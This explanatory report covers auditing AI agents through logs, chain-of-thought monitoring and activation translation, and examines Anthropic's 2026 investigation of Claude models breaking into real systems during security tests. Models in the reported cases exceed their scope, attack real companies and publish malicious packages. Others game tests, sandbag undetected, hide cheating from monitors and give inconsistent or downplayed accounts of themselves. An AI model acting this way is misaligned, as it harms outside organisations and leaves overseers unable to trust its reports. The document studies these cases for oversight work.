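One remedy is to make the action wait for the record. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead. The service saves each decision to a hash chain before answering, and returns an error if the save fails. Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and found no delivered decision missing from the chain. In a control version, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, but every chain still passed verification, so the check did not detect the losses.

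The service spent about 45% of its time per decision writing the record, even when it was not busy. On Shaw's laptop, it could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer organisation. The chain included 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, so an entry proves that the service made a decision, not that the agent acted on it. The guarantee covers only calls that go through the service.

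Numbering the entries can also help, if the numbers are assigned at a point each action has to pass through. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes such numbering for model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, so that a lost entry leaves a gap in the sequence. An action that takes an unmonitored route gets no number, so it leaves no gap.

### Comparing two logs

The $500 refund would appear on the shop's bank statement. To find events missing from the agent's log, an operator needs a second record that the agent does not write, such as one kept by a payment company, a mail gateway or a file store. The operator should compare the two records, because a payment with no log entry suggests an omission, and a log entry with no payment suggests that the action was invented or failed.

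*Hearsay* (2026) describes such a comparison for the log that an agent's harness writes. A separate process records every message between the harness and the model, and a program checks each log for items missing from the other. Zhao reports that a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while the outside log caught all 28. The sample is small, but the proof predicts the chain's failure. People given both logs answered questions about the run no better than before, so it makes sense to have a program compare them.

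Pistachio's article notes that when Copilot reads a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's file store, the audit log shows a Copilot record instead of the usual file-access event. Korman considers this correct, because the user did not open the file directly. However, a customer who checks Copilot records against SharePoint's access log, matching them by user, file and time, may therefore find no separate event that could reveal a missing file reference.

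If a file store does record an agent's reads, it may list them under the user's name. A Microsoft employee, answering on the page for a 2024 question session by Gilbert of Microsoft, said the company attributes the files Copilot accesses to the user because Copilot acts on the user's behalf. Suppose a store shows that Maria's account read the salary file at 10:02 and 10:05, but the agent's log shows only the 10:05 read. Either Maria opened the file herself at 10:02, or the agent did and its log omitted the read.

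Zhao constructs a similar case with e-mail. An agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external e-mails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that is not logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao calls the case "undecidable" until another record, such as the identifier of the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent the e-mail. Separate identities for agents would also help show this.

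Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, a white paper that promotes Copilot over its competitors, describes two ways outside AI tools get files from SharePoint. Some request a file each time they need it, so SharePoint can log every request. Others copy files to their own servers in advance. SharePoint can log the copying but not later reads of the copies, so comparing SharePoint's log with the agent's would not reveal a read that the agent failed to log.

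To compare the logs, the operator also has to store a second log, get both systems to use a common identifier for each action, wait for late entries and have somebody investigate each mismatch. The second log also records what employees do, so Zhao recommends keeping only the fields the check needs and limiting who can read them and for how long.

An operator without a second log can test the one it has by performing known actions and checking that each one appears. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test on Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August 2025 the researchers changed settings on an agent, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, including sharing an agent and altering how its users sign in, had produced no event. Microsoft fixed all four by October,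 but two were missing again in November. In March 2026 Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. An operator has to repeat this kind of test as the product changes, and it can reveal current gaps in a log but can't recover events that were never recorded.

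## Experiments on whether recorded reasoning explains an agent's actions

A second log can show a refund that is missing from an agent's own log, but it can't show why the agent issued it. To find the reason, an investigator will usually look for text labelled "reasoning" in the log. That label can cover four kinds of text, only one of which could have influenced the refund.

### Four kinds of text called reasoning

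Suppose the shop's agent paid for the coffee machine because it had opened the old copy of the refund policy. The log might contain any of these texts.

| Text in the log | Who writes it, and when | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | the agent's model, before it acts | "Bought 45 days ago. The policy page allows 60. Within the limit, so pay." |
| Supplier's summary | a second model, from the full reasoning | "Compared the purchase date with the policy and approved the refund." |
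| Later explanation | the agent's model, when somebody asks | "I approved the refund because the claim met our policy." |
| Reconstruction | a different model, from the run's inputs and outputs | "The agent probably relied on an outdated policy page." |

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own reasoning. Once the model has written that the policy allows 60 days, it uses that sentence when it requests the payment. The written reasoning is therefore part of the process that led to the refund. But the model also computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token, and much of that computation never appears in the text.

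The supplier's summary is a step further away. The summary in the table leaves out the 60 days, the only detail that would lead the shop to the old page.

A model that explains its action after the money has gone may be able to reread the run, but it may also produce a plausible story to fit the outcome, as Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023. A reconstruction comes from a model that was not used in the run and has only the log to work from.

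An operator that stores more than one of these texts should label them separately. "The claim met our policy" is much better evidence if the model wrote it before paying than if it wrote it after a manager complained.

### Why suppliers hold back the full text

The supplier decides how much of the written reasoning an operator receives. OpenAI's Codex returns a short summary and an encrypted block, and Anthropic's toolkit has a setting that controls whether developers receive reasoning text. An operator that runs an openly available model on its own machines has the full text.

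OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives a reason for withholding a model's raw reasoning from the public. The reasoning may contain material that breaks the company's usage policies. OpenAI could train the model to keep its reasoning presentable, but it argues that this would ruin the reasoning as evidence. OpenAI prefers to leave the reasoning alone and have a separate model summarise or clean it for users.

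An OpenAI experiment supports that argument. OpenAI was training a reasoning model to complete partly finished programs so that they passed all their tests. A second model, GPT-4o, checked for cheating and caught far more of it when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. In one case the model in training wrote that it could make the test software skip every test, then added the code to do so.

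The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. In one run, the reasoning looked like ordinary debugging of where a counter goes up, but the model then replaced the check inside the test with a line that does nothing. In this part of the experiment, the monitor saw only the reasoning. A monitor that also saw the code would have had a good chance of detecting the deleted check, which is a reason for operators to keep both the reasoning and the code.

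This is a good reason to avoid training reasoning to look harmless and to put a filter between the raw text and the public. It is a weaker reason to refuse the full text to a business investigating its own agent. The supplier can read that text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model announced that the company would monitor all outside use in which the model calls tools, with a system that parallels its internal one. The internal system covers whole runs, including the reasoning. A supplier may therefore have better evidence of why an agent acted than the operator responsible for the action.

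### Less to read in the newest models

Researchers test written reasoning for two properties. Faithfulness is how accurately the reasoning reflects what led to the action. Monitorability is how well a monitor (a person or another model) can predict something about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and the company's internal monitors sometimes missed its sabotage.

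Astra's output is harder to monitor than a similar amount of Sol's at most lengths, so the smaller amount of reasoning only partly explains the difference. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's documentation, which reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade, and an ordinary customer service agent isn't given that instruction. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. An operator that switches from Sol to Astra might expect fewer incidents but poorer evidence about each one.

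Lindsey (2026), a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, similarly reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this trend as one reason the team, which studies what happens inside models, has changed its priorities.

### A hint test worked by hand

The best-known test of faithfulness is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues. The researchers asked a model the same question with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it.

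Suppose researchers ask a model which of four cities is furthest north: (A) Rome, (B) Madrid, (C) Istanbul or (D) Naples. The model answers A, which is correct. The researchers ask again, adding that an answer key gives C, and this time the model answers C.

Reasoning such as "The key gives C, so I'll choose C" passes the test, while "Istanbul is close to the Black Sea, well north of the Mediterranean cities, so C" fails. Somebody who read only the second version would think the model had made a mistake in geography, but the same model had answered A without the hint.

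A single switch is weak evidence that the hint changed the answer, because a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose the researchers use 200 questions with four options each, and every hint points to an option the model had not chosen. The model switches to the hinted option on 60 questions and to one of the two other options on 12. No hint pointed to those 12 answers, so they give an estimate of ordinary variation, about 6 switches per option. By that estimate, about 6 of the 60 switches would have happened without the hint, and the hint caused the other 54.

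If the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of the 60 switches, the raw rate is 25%. If all 15 are among the 54 switches that the hint caused, the corrected rate is 15/54, or about 28%. The correction applies only to the group as a whole, because nobody can tell which 6 switches happened by chance.

In the actual study, models trained to reason often acknowledged their reliance on the hint less than 20% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this result among extensive evidence of unfaithful reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), however, describes a study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which tested whether the model would defer to the user's opinion. *Lie to Me* also reviews evidence that faithfulness varies with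 the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. The percentages from these studies therefore cannot be used as estimates for a shop's refund agent.

The method is more useful to an operator than the percentages. Suppose the customer's refund request included a line telling the agent to approve the claim, but the agent's reasoning doesn't mention it. The shop could run the case 20 times with the line and 20 times without it, using a copy of the payment tool that moves no money. If the agent pays 17 times with the line and twice without it, the line made the difference. If it pays 17 times with the line and 16 times without it, the shop should look for another cause, perhaps the policy page. The comparison requires the full inputs and the exact version of the agent from that day, and it can test only causes that somebody thinks to remove.

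### Predicting behaviour from the reasoning

An operator may not need a complete account of an agent's reasons if the agent's written reasoning, usually called its "chain of thought", is good enough to show which runs went wrong. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured this with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments.

Some of the evaluations change the agent's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can find evidence of the change in the reasoning. Others use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that needs one of a few theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. The remaining evaluations use behaviour that researchers can check separately, such as cheating on a coding task, and test whether the monitor can predict it.

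OpenAI's charts show each monitor's G-mean², which is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of clean cases that it does not flag. Suppose an agent cheats in 20 of 100 runs. A monitor that flags 16 of those 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything scores 0 × 1 = 0, even though it is right about 80 of the 100 runs.

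Monitors that score well can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If 10 of a shop's 10,000 refunds are improper, the same monitor would flag 8 of those 10, along with 999 proper refunds. Somebody would have to read about 126 flagged runs for each improper refund caught.

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI singles out one exception, which is that monitorability was very low in a test of whether a model's reasoning shows that it is trying to please the user. This weakness could be a problem in customer service, where an agent might approve a claim to please the customer.

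Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained a family of models, using up to a hundred times as much computing power for the initial training of some as for others. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, it used more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The company trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

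OpenAI checked whether reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor. In two of its large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little, but OpenAI warned that this might not hold at a larger scale. Astra's monitorability was lower nine months later, so the earlier results could not be relied on for the next generation of models. This doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the decline.

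The evaluations also partly support asking an agent about its reasons afterwards. OpenAI kept the original request, reasoning and answer in the model's prompt and added a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This generally improved monitoring, especially when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. The model wrote new reasoning before it answered the added question, and monitoring improved less when the monitor saw only the new answer than when it also saw the new reasoning. This suggests the models were less open in their answers than in their reasoning.

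OpenAI calls these results preliminary. They are also hard for a customer to use, because the supplier may return only a summary of the new reasoning. An operator should at least keep any encrypted reasoning from the original run, since the model may need it to answer questions about what it did.

### When a model has to write things down

These experiments suggest that a monitor can often learn more from an agent's reasoning than from its actions alone, but that the reasoning can omit what decided the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued for the first point in a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*.

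The way a language model computes may explain how both can be true. A model passes its activations through a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on earlier ones before it must produce some text. If a task needs more steps, the model can write down an intermediate result and continue from it.

For example, suppose we have a list of each employee's manager and want to find the manager of the manager of Maria's manager. Each look-up depends on the one before. A model may be able to do these three look-ups without writing anything, but for a long enough chain it has to write down the intermediate names, which a monitor can then read.

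A model can take an answer from a hint with almost no working, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. Cheating on a set of software tests can take several steps, such as finding out how the tests run, choosing a file and writing code that skips them. A model that needs to plan those steps in writing leaves evidence of the plan. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also finds that the difficulty of a task affects how much the written reasoning determines the result. It tests this by inserting an error into the reasoning and checking whether the rest of the model's work follows the error. If the model still reaches the right answer, it did not depend on the text.

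Models can do increasingly long tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The plausible range is 8 minutes to an hour, and the estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. An earlier forecast, using data up to April 2026, had a median prediction that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

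The refund decision is well within that range. A clerk could compare a purchase date with a policy in a couple of minutes, so a model like Astra could probably make the decision without relying on written reasoning. An agent that works for eight hours may make hundreds of choices this small. The argument that long tasks force a model to write down its steps applies to the parts of a run where many steps depend on each other, so an operator can't assume that it covers every payment in the run.

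*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) draws a related distinction by treating oversight as a chain from the model's internal computation to its reasoning, and from there to the monitor, with further links to the action when the model is an agent. Each link can fail separately, so a test of one is poor evidence about the others. A faithful account of a refund could run to thousands of words, and the monitor could miss the one line about the old policy. An unfaithful account might still be useful for monitoring if, for example, an agent always wrote unusually short reasoning when under attack.

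There is also less evidence about long agent runs than about exam questions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied models trained to reason more briefly, which makes them cheaper to run, and found that the shorter reasoning was not always worse for oversight. But the researchers could not extend the test to complex agent tasks with hidden objectives, because even their 32-billion-parameter models could not complete the tasks reliably enough.

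### Translating internal activity into text

Because written reasoning can omit what mattered, another approach is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning activations into sentences. One modified copy of the model writes a description of the activations, and another copy reconstructs them from that description alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. Leaving out something important makes the activations harder to reconstruct, so training favours more informative descriptions.

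Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this procedure does not directly reward V for descriptions that are true or easy to understand. They tested the method on three Claude models and found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They also checked their case studies with independent methods.

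Anthropic used the method to look for signs that a model had recognised a test without mentioning it. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed such signs 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. This matters to operators that test agents before release, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better in it than it will with customers, and its written reasoning may not show that it recognised the test.

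In another experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor then tried to discover the motivation without seeing the training data that caused it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions, and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals.

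The descriptions can also be wrong. According to one, a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but it did not. A reader can catch such a mistake by checking the transcript, but there is no similar check for a false description of the model's reasons. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions, and try to confirm those themes by other means before fully trusting them.

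Another limit is the computation required, because each description takes hundreds of tokens. If a model writes 640 tokens while deciding on one refund, a 300-token description of the activations at every token would take 192,000 tokens in total.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible, and that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its live systems. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also writes that investigations of incidents, such as the 2026 cases in which Claude models broke into real systems, often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

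Most operators can't make these translations themselves, because suppliers that run models on their own servers don't normally give customers the activations. Anthropic has released its code, along with trained translators for several openly available models, so an operator that runs one of those models could try the method on a disputed case.

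## Anthropic's 2026 search of stored transcripts for real break-ins

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the stored transcripts of 141,006 test runs and within a day found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It later found a fourth. The transcripts contained the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, which gave Anthropic more evidence than most operators would have. Explaining the incidents was harder than finding them, and within six weeks Anthropic had changed its account of why the models acted as they did.

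All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, a common kind of cybersecurity test in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret, the flag, from another machine. Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

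| Model | Runs | What happened outside the test | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and copied and changed user records | in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | the session timed out |
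| An internal research model | 1 | entered an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down | the model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | entered an outside organisation's machine after making its own target unreachable by accident | the model used up its token budget |

### From break-in to discovery

An incident at OpenAI prompted the review. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reading its own transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July, sent notices to Irregular and the affected organisations on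 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so the evidence had been in storage for about 12 to 16 weeks. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August, six to eight months later.

The affected organisations could in principle have found the break-ins in their own access logs, but the two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything. Discovery therefore depended on someone reading the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the runs as they happened would have helped.

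According to a correction in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, the test environment was already connected to the internet, so the models did not "escape" from it. This may be one reason nobody noticed the break-ins, because an escape usually leaves a conspicuous step in the transcript. In these runs, the first contact with the outside world was a network request much like the thousands before it.

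In the January run, the Opus 4.6 version found that it had made its task impossible and used a command to abort the task. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness, and the model tried to end the task seven more times. An alarm for failed attempts to end a task might have led somebody to this run at the time.

### Why the first search missed an incident

Anthropic limited its July search to runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent searches the transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from environments that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. One of those transcripts contained the January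 incident.

The incidents happened because Anthropic was wrong about which environments had internet access, and the first search relied on a judgement about the same thing. An accurate list of test environments and their network connections would have helped with both. Searching transcripts can't make up for a missing list if people choose which ones to search based on their own assumptions.

The second search relied less on such assumptions. Anthropic's September report describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts. They included all those from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, subagents (agents that another agent starts), and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage searched the text for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2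 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic already knew of all four incidents when it began this scan, so the scan's contribution was evidence that there were probably no more like them. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, incorrectly presents the scan as having identified the four incidents.

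### What the numbers imply for human review

The first stage cut the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, or about one in 52. The four incidents involved seven runs, so Claude was looking for seven transcripts among those 9.2 million, or one in about 1.3 million. Among all 481 million, the rate was one in about 69 million.

People could not have read all these transcripts. The table shows how long one person would take to read each set, at five minutes per transcript and 1,800 working hours a year.

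| Set of transcripts | Number | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| July search | 141,006 | 6.5 person-years |
| Second search, after the first-stage filter | 9.2 million | about 430 person-years |
| Second search, everything | 481 million | about 22,000 person-years |

Five minutes would also be far too short for the transcripts that mattered. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the Mythos 5 run contained 1,881 actions.

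A random sample of the runs would probably have missed the break-ins unless it was very large. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July search contained a break-in, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one. For a 50% chance, the reviewer would have had to read about 15,400.

The same arithmetic applies to storage. If Anthropic had kept only one transcript in ten, chosen at random, to save money, there would have been a 48% chance that it kept none of the seven. The search was possible because the company, by its own account, generally stores the records of its benchmark tests.

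A model can read the transcripts, but people still have to check what it flags. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, staff would have had 9,200 false alarms to check. Anthropic's report doesn't include an error rate for either stage.

Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search worked. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The four were also alike, since they all came from one partner's environments, and Anthropic knew what they looked like before it designed the search. A different kind of incident might be harder to find. For example, if an agent ran a script that contacted an outside server without printing the address, the first stage might have had nothing to flag.

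### What the models "believed"

The July report said that Mythos 5 believed the public software repository was part of the simulation. The evidence for this and its other claims about the models' beliefs was the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the internet as simulated. The report described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test set-up.

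In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had said. It now saw two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm.

The change also affected which model looked worst. In July, Anthropic singled out Opus 4.7 as the only model that continued an attack after learning that it was probably in a real environment. In September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 had written plainly that its target was real, while Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Taking what both models wrote at face value had made Opus 4.7 look worse, even though its reasoning was more accurate.

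Controlled experiments had already shown that a model's written reasoning can omit what decided its answer. The investigators now faced this problem in a real incident, with no agreed account of its cause. They tried several ways of checking the reasoning against other evidence.

### Showing the evidence out of context

Anthropic's researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. They showed each tool result from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably real. In the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% of the results as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

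The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked the model during the run. But the result barely changes when the cases where the reasoning did not address the question are left out. In the remaining cases, the model recognised real evidence less than 2% of the time.

A more serious objection is that the copies had not seen the original prompt, in which the operator told the model it had no internet access. Anyone who trusts that statement has a fair reason to interpret ambiguous evidence as simulated, so part of the gap could be a sensible response to false information. Whether the rest counts as bias depends on how much contrary evidence should have been needed to outweigh the prompt.

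The internal research model did better on the same check. While it was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it treated 31% of the evidence as a sign of a real system, compared with 66% when a separate copy saw each piece alone. The figure for Mythos 5's reasoning was 1%, and Anthropic takes the difference between the two models as a sign that Mythos 5 was somewhat more biased. Anthropic attributes part of that difference to the fact that the 31% covers only the period of deliberation, whereas Mythos 5 hardly debated the question.

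### Interrupting the run with a question

The researchers also cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question from a person and recorded the model's answer, to simulate somebody interrupting the run. Unlike an agent asked to explain itself after the event, the model has only the transcript up to that point.

Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250, and was near zero when the model published the package, more than a thousand actions later. The false statement about internet access was there from the start, so it can't explain the fall by itself. The model's own earlier actions seem to have shaped its later answers.

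The answers also depended on what was in the prompt. Twice during the run, the harness shortened the conversation history to make room. After the second shortening, the share of answers acknowledging real effects jumped back to about 40%, then settled at around 30%. An investigator who asked the same question a few steps earlier or later could have reached a different conclusion about what the model believed.

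Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% for an ordinary question). Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model plays down its concerns when it communicates with people. Another possible explanation is that the offer of privacy suggests to the model that there is something to admit.

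Opus 4.7 is an even clearer example of this difficulty. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that the permission did not. The second question makes the right answer fairly obvious, so these admissions are weak evidence that the model knew this during the attack.

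Some of Mythos 5's answers also contradicted each other. When it admitted a chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and it stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. At least one answer in each contradictory pair can't be an honest report of what the model believed, but the method doesn't show which one.

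### Rerunning the model with altered evidence

Reruns test what affected the model's actions without relying on the model's own explanation. The researchers chose a point in the transcript, edited what came before it, and ran the model from there many times.

One such point was just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. With the transcript unchanged, about 11% of reruns included reasoning that the target might be real. When the researchers added signs of a real system, that share rose to 88%, but the share of reruns in which the model acted outside the test stayed at roughly 45%. That steady rate is hard to reconcile with the July explanation that the model acted because it thought the internet was simulated.

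Part of the July explanation still holds, however. Strong hints did not stop the model, but when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, it never went ahead by its original route. In 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7 responded differently. Adding a record that showed the target was an established business made no real difference, as the model engaged with the company's system in 69% of reruns without the record and 67% with it. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading information. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. These results fit what Opus 4.7 wrote during the run, that the target was real but part of the exercise. Unlike Mythos 5's reasoning, Opus 4.7's was therefore a fairly good guide to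 what would change its behaviour.

Reruns also weakened the most encouraging finding from July. The internal research model had stopped when it recognised a real company, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When the researchers reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. If a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. A transcript records only one run, and this one happened to record an unusual outcome.

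Another experiment suggests why the models kept going. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

The method has limits. Inserted text may look out of place, and in longer reruns another Claude model made up the tool results, so the conditions differ from the original. The reruns also start partway through a transcript that may already contain harmful actions, which the model may simply be continuing.

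### Looking at internal activity

Anthropic also examined the models' activations with two tools. One was the method described earlier for translating activations into text, and the other measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. In the Mythos 5 run, the reasoning accompanying 234 actions described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these actions (19%), the translated activations suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby reasoning did. The second tool found signs of uncertainty slightly more often where the model described its environment as simulated (11.6% of positions in the text) than in similar passages (8.2%).

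These findings are suggestive, but the translations can be false. The 19% would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which the same phrases appear in environments that really are simulated. Some translated text can also be read innocently. For example, one passage described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the phrase may only describe the visible text. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive by itself.

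### How much weight each check can bear

The researchers got most of these percentages by using language models to classify thousands of answers and passages of reasoning. Staff read examples but could not check everything. A classifier that is too strict or too lenient will distort a single percentage, but it should distort two conditions in a similar way, so Anthropic has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as reruns with and without a piece of evidence.

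Even so, the company says it trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That preference seems questionable for Mythos 5, since both depend on the model describing itself honestly and accurately, and the investigators were trying to establish whether it does so. The reruns are better evidence of what would have stopped the model. They don't settle what it believed, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

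An operator often doesn't need to answer that question. To prevent a repeat, it is more useful to know that Opus 4.7 responds to a notice about permission, and that a reminder to Mythos 5 becomes less effective within a few turns. The choice of monitoring also matters, because a monitor that relied on written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

Transcripts can also lead to mistakes about what happened. On 10 September, Anthropic corrected two details in its new report. It had written that the malicious package stayed online for about 90 minutes, but the package was online for under an hour. It had also written that the internal research model got into several neighbouring systems, but the model got into only one of the several it tried to access.

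### Checks from outside Anthropic

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, provides some independent evidence about Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access in that case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

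In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI studied the model in simulated versions of the test. They report that it often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These findings support Anthropic's revised view of the model, although they can't show what happened in the earlier run. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

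METR's investigation should provide a more direct check. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

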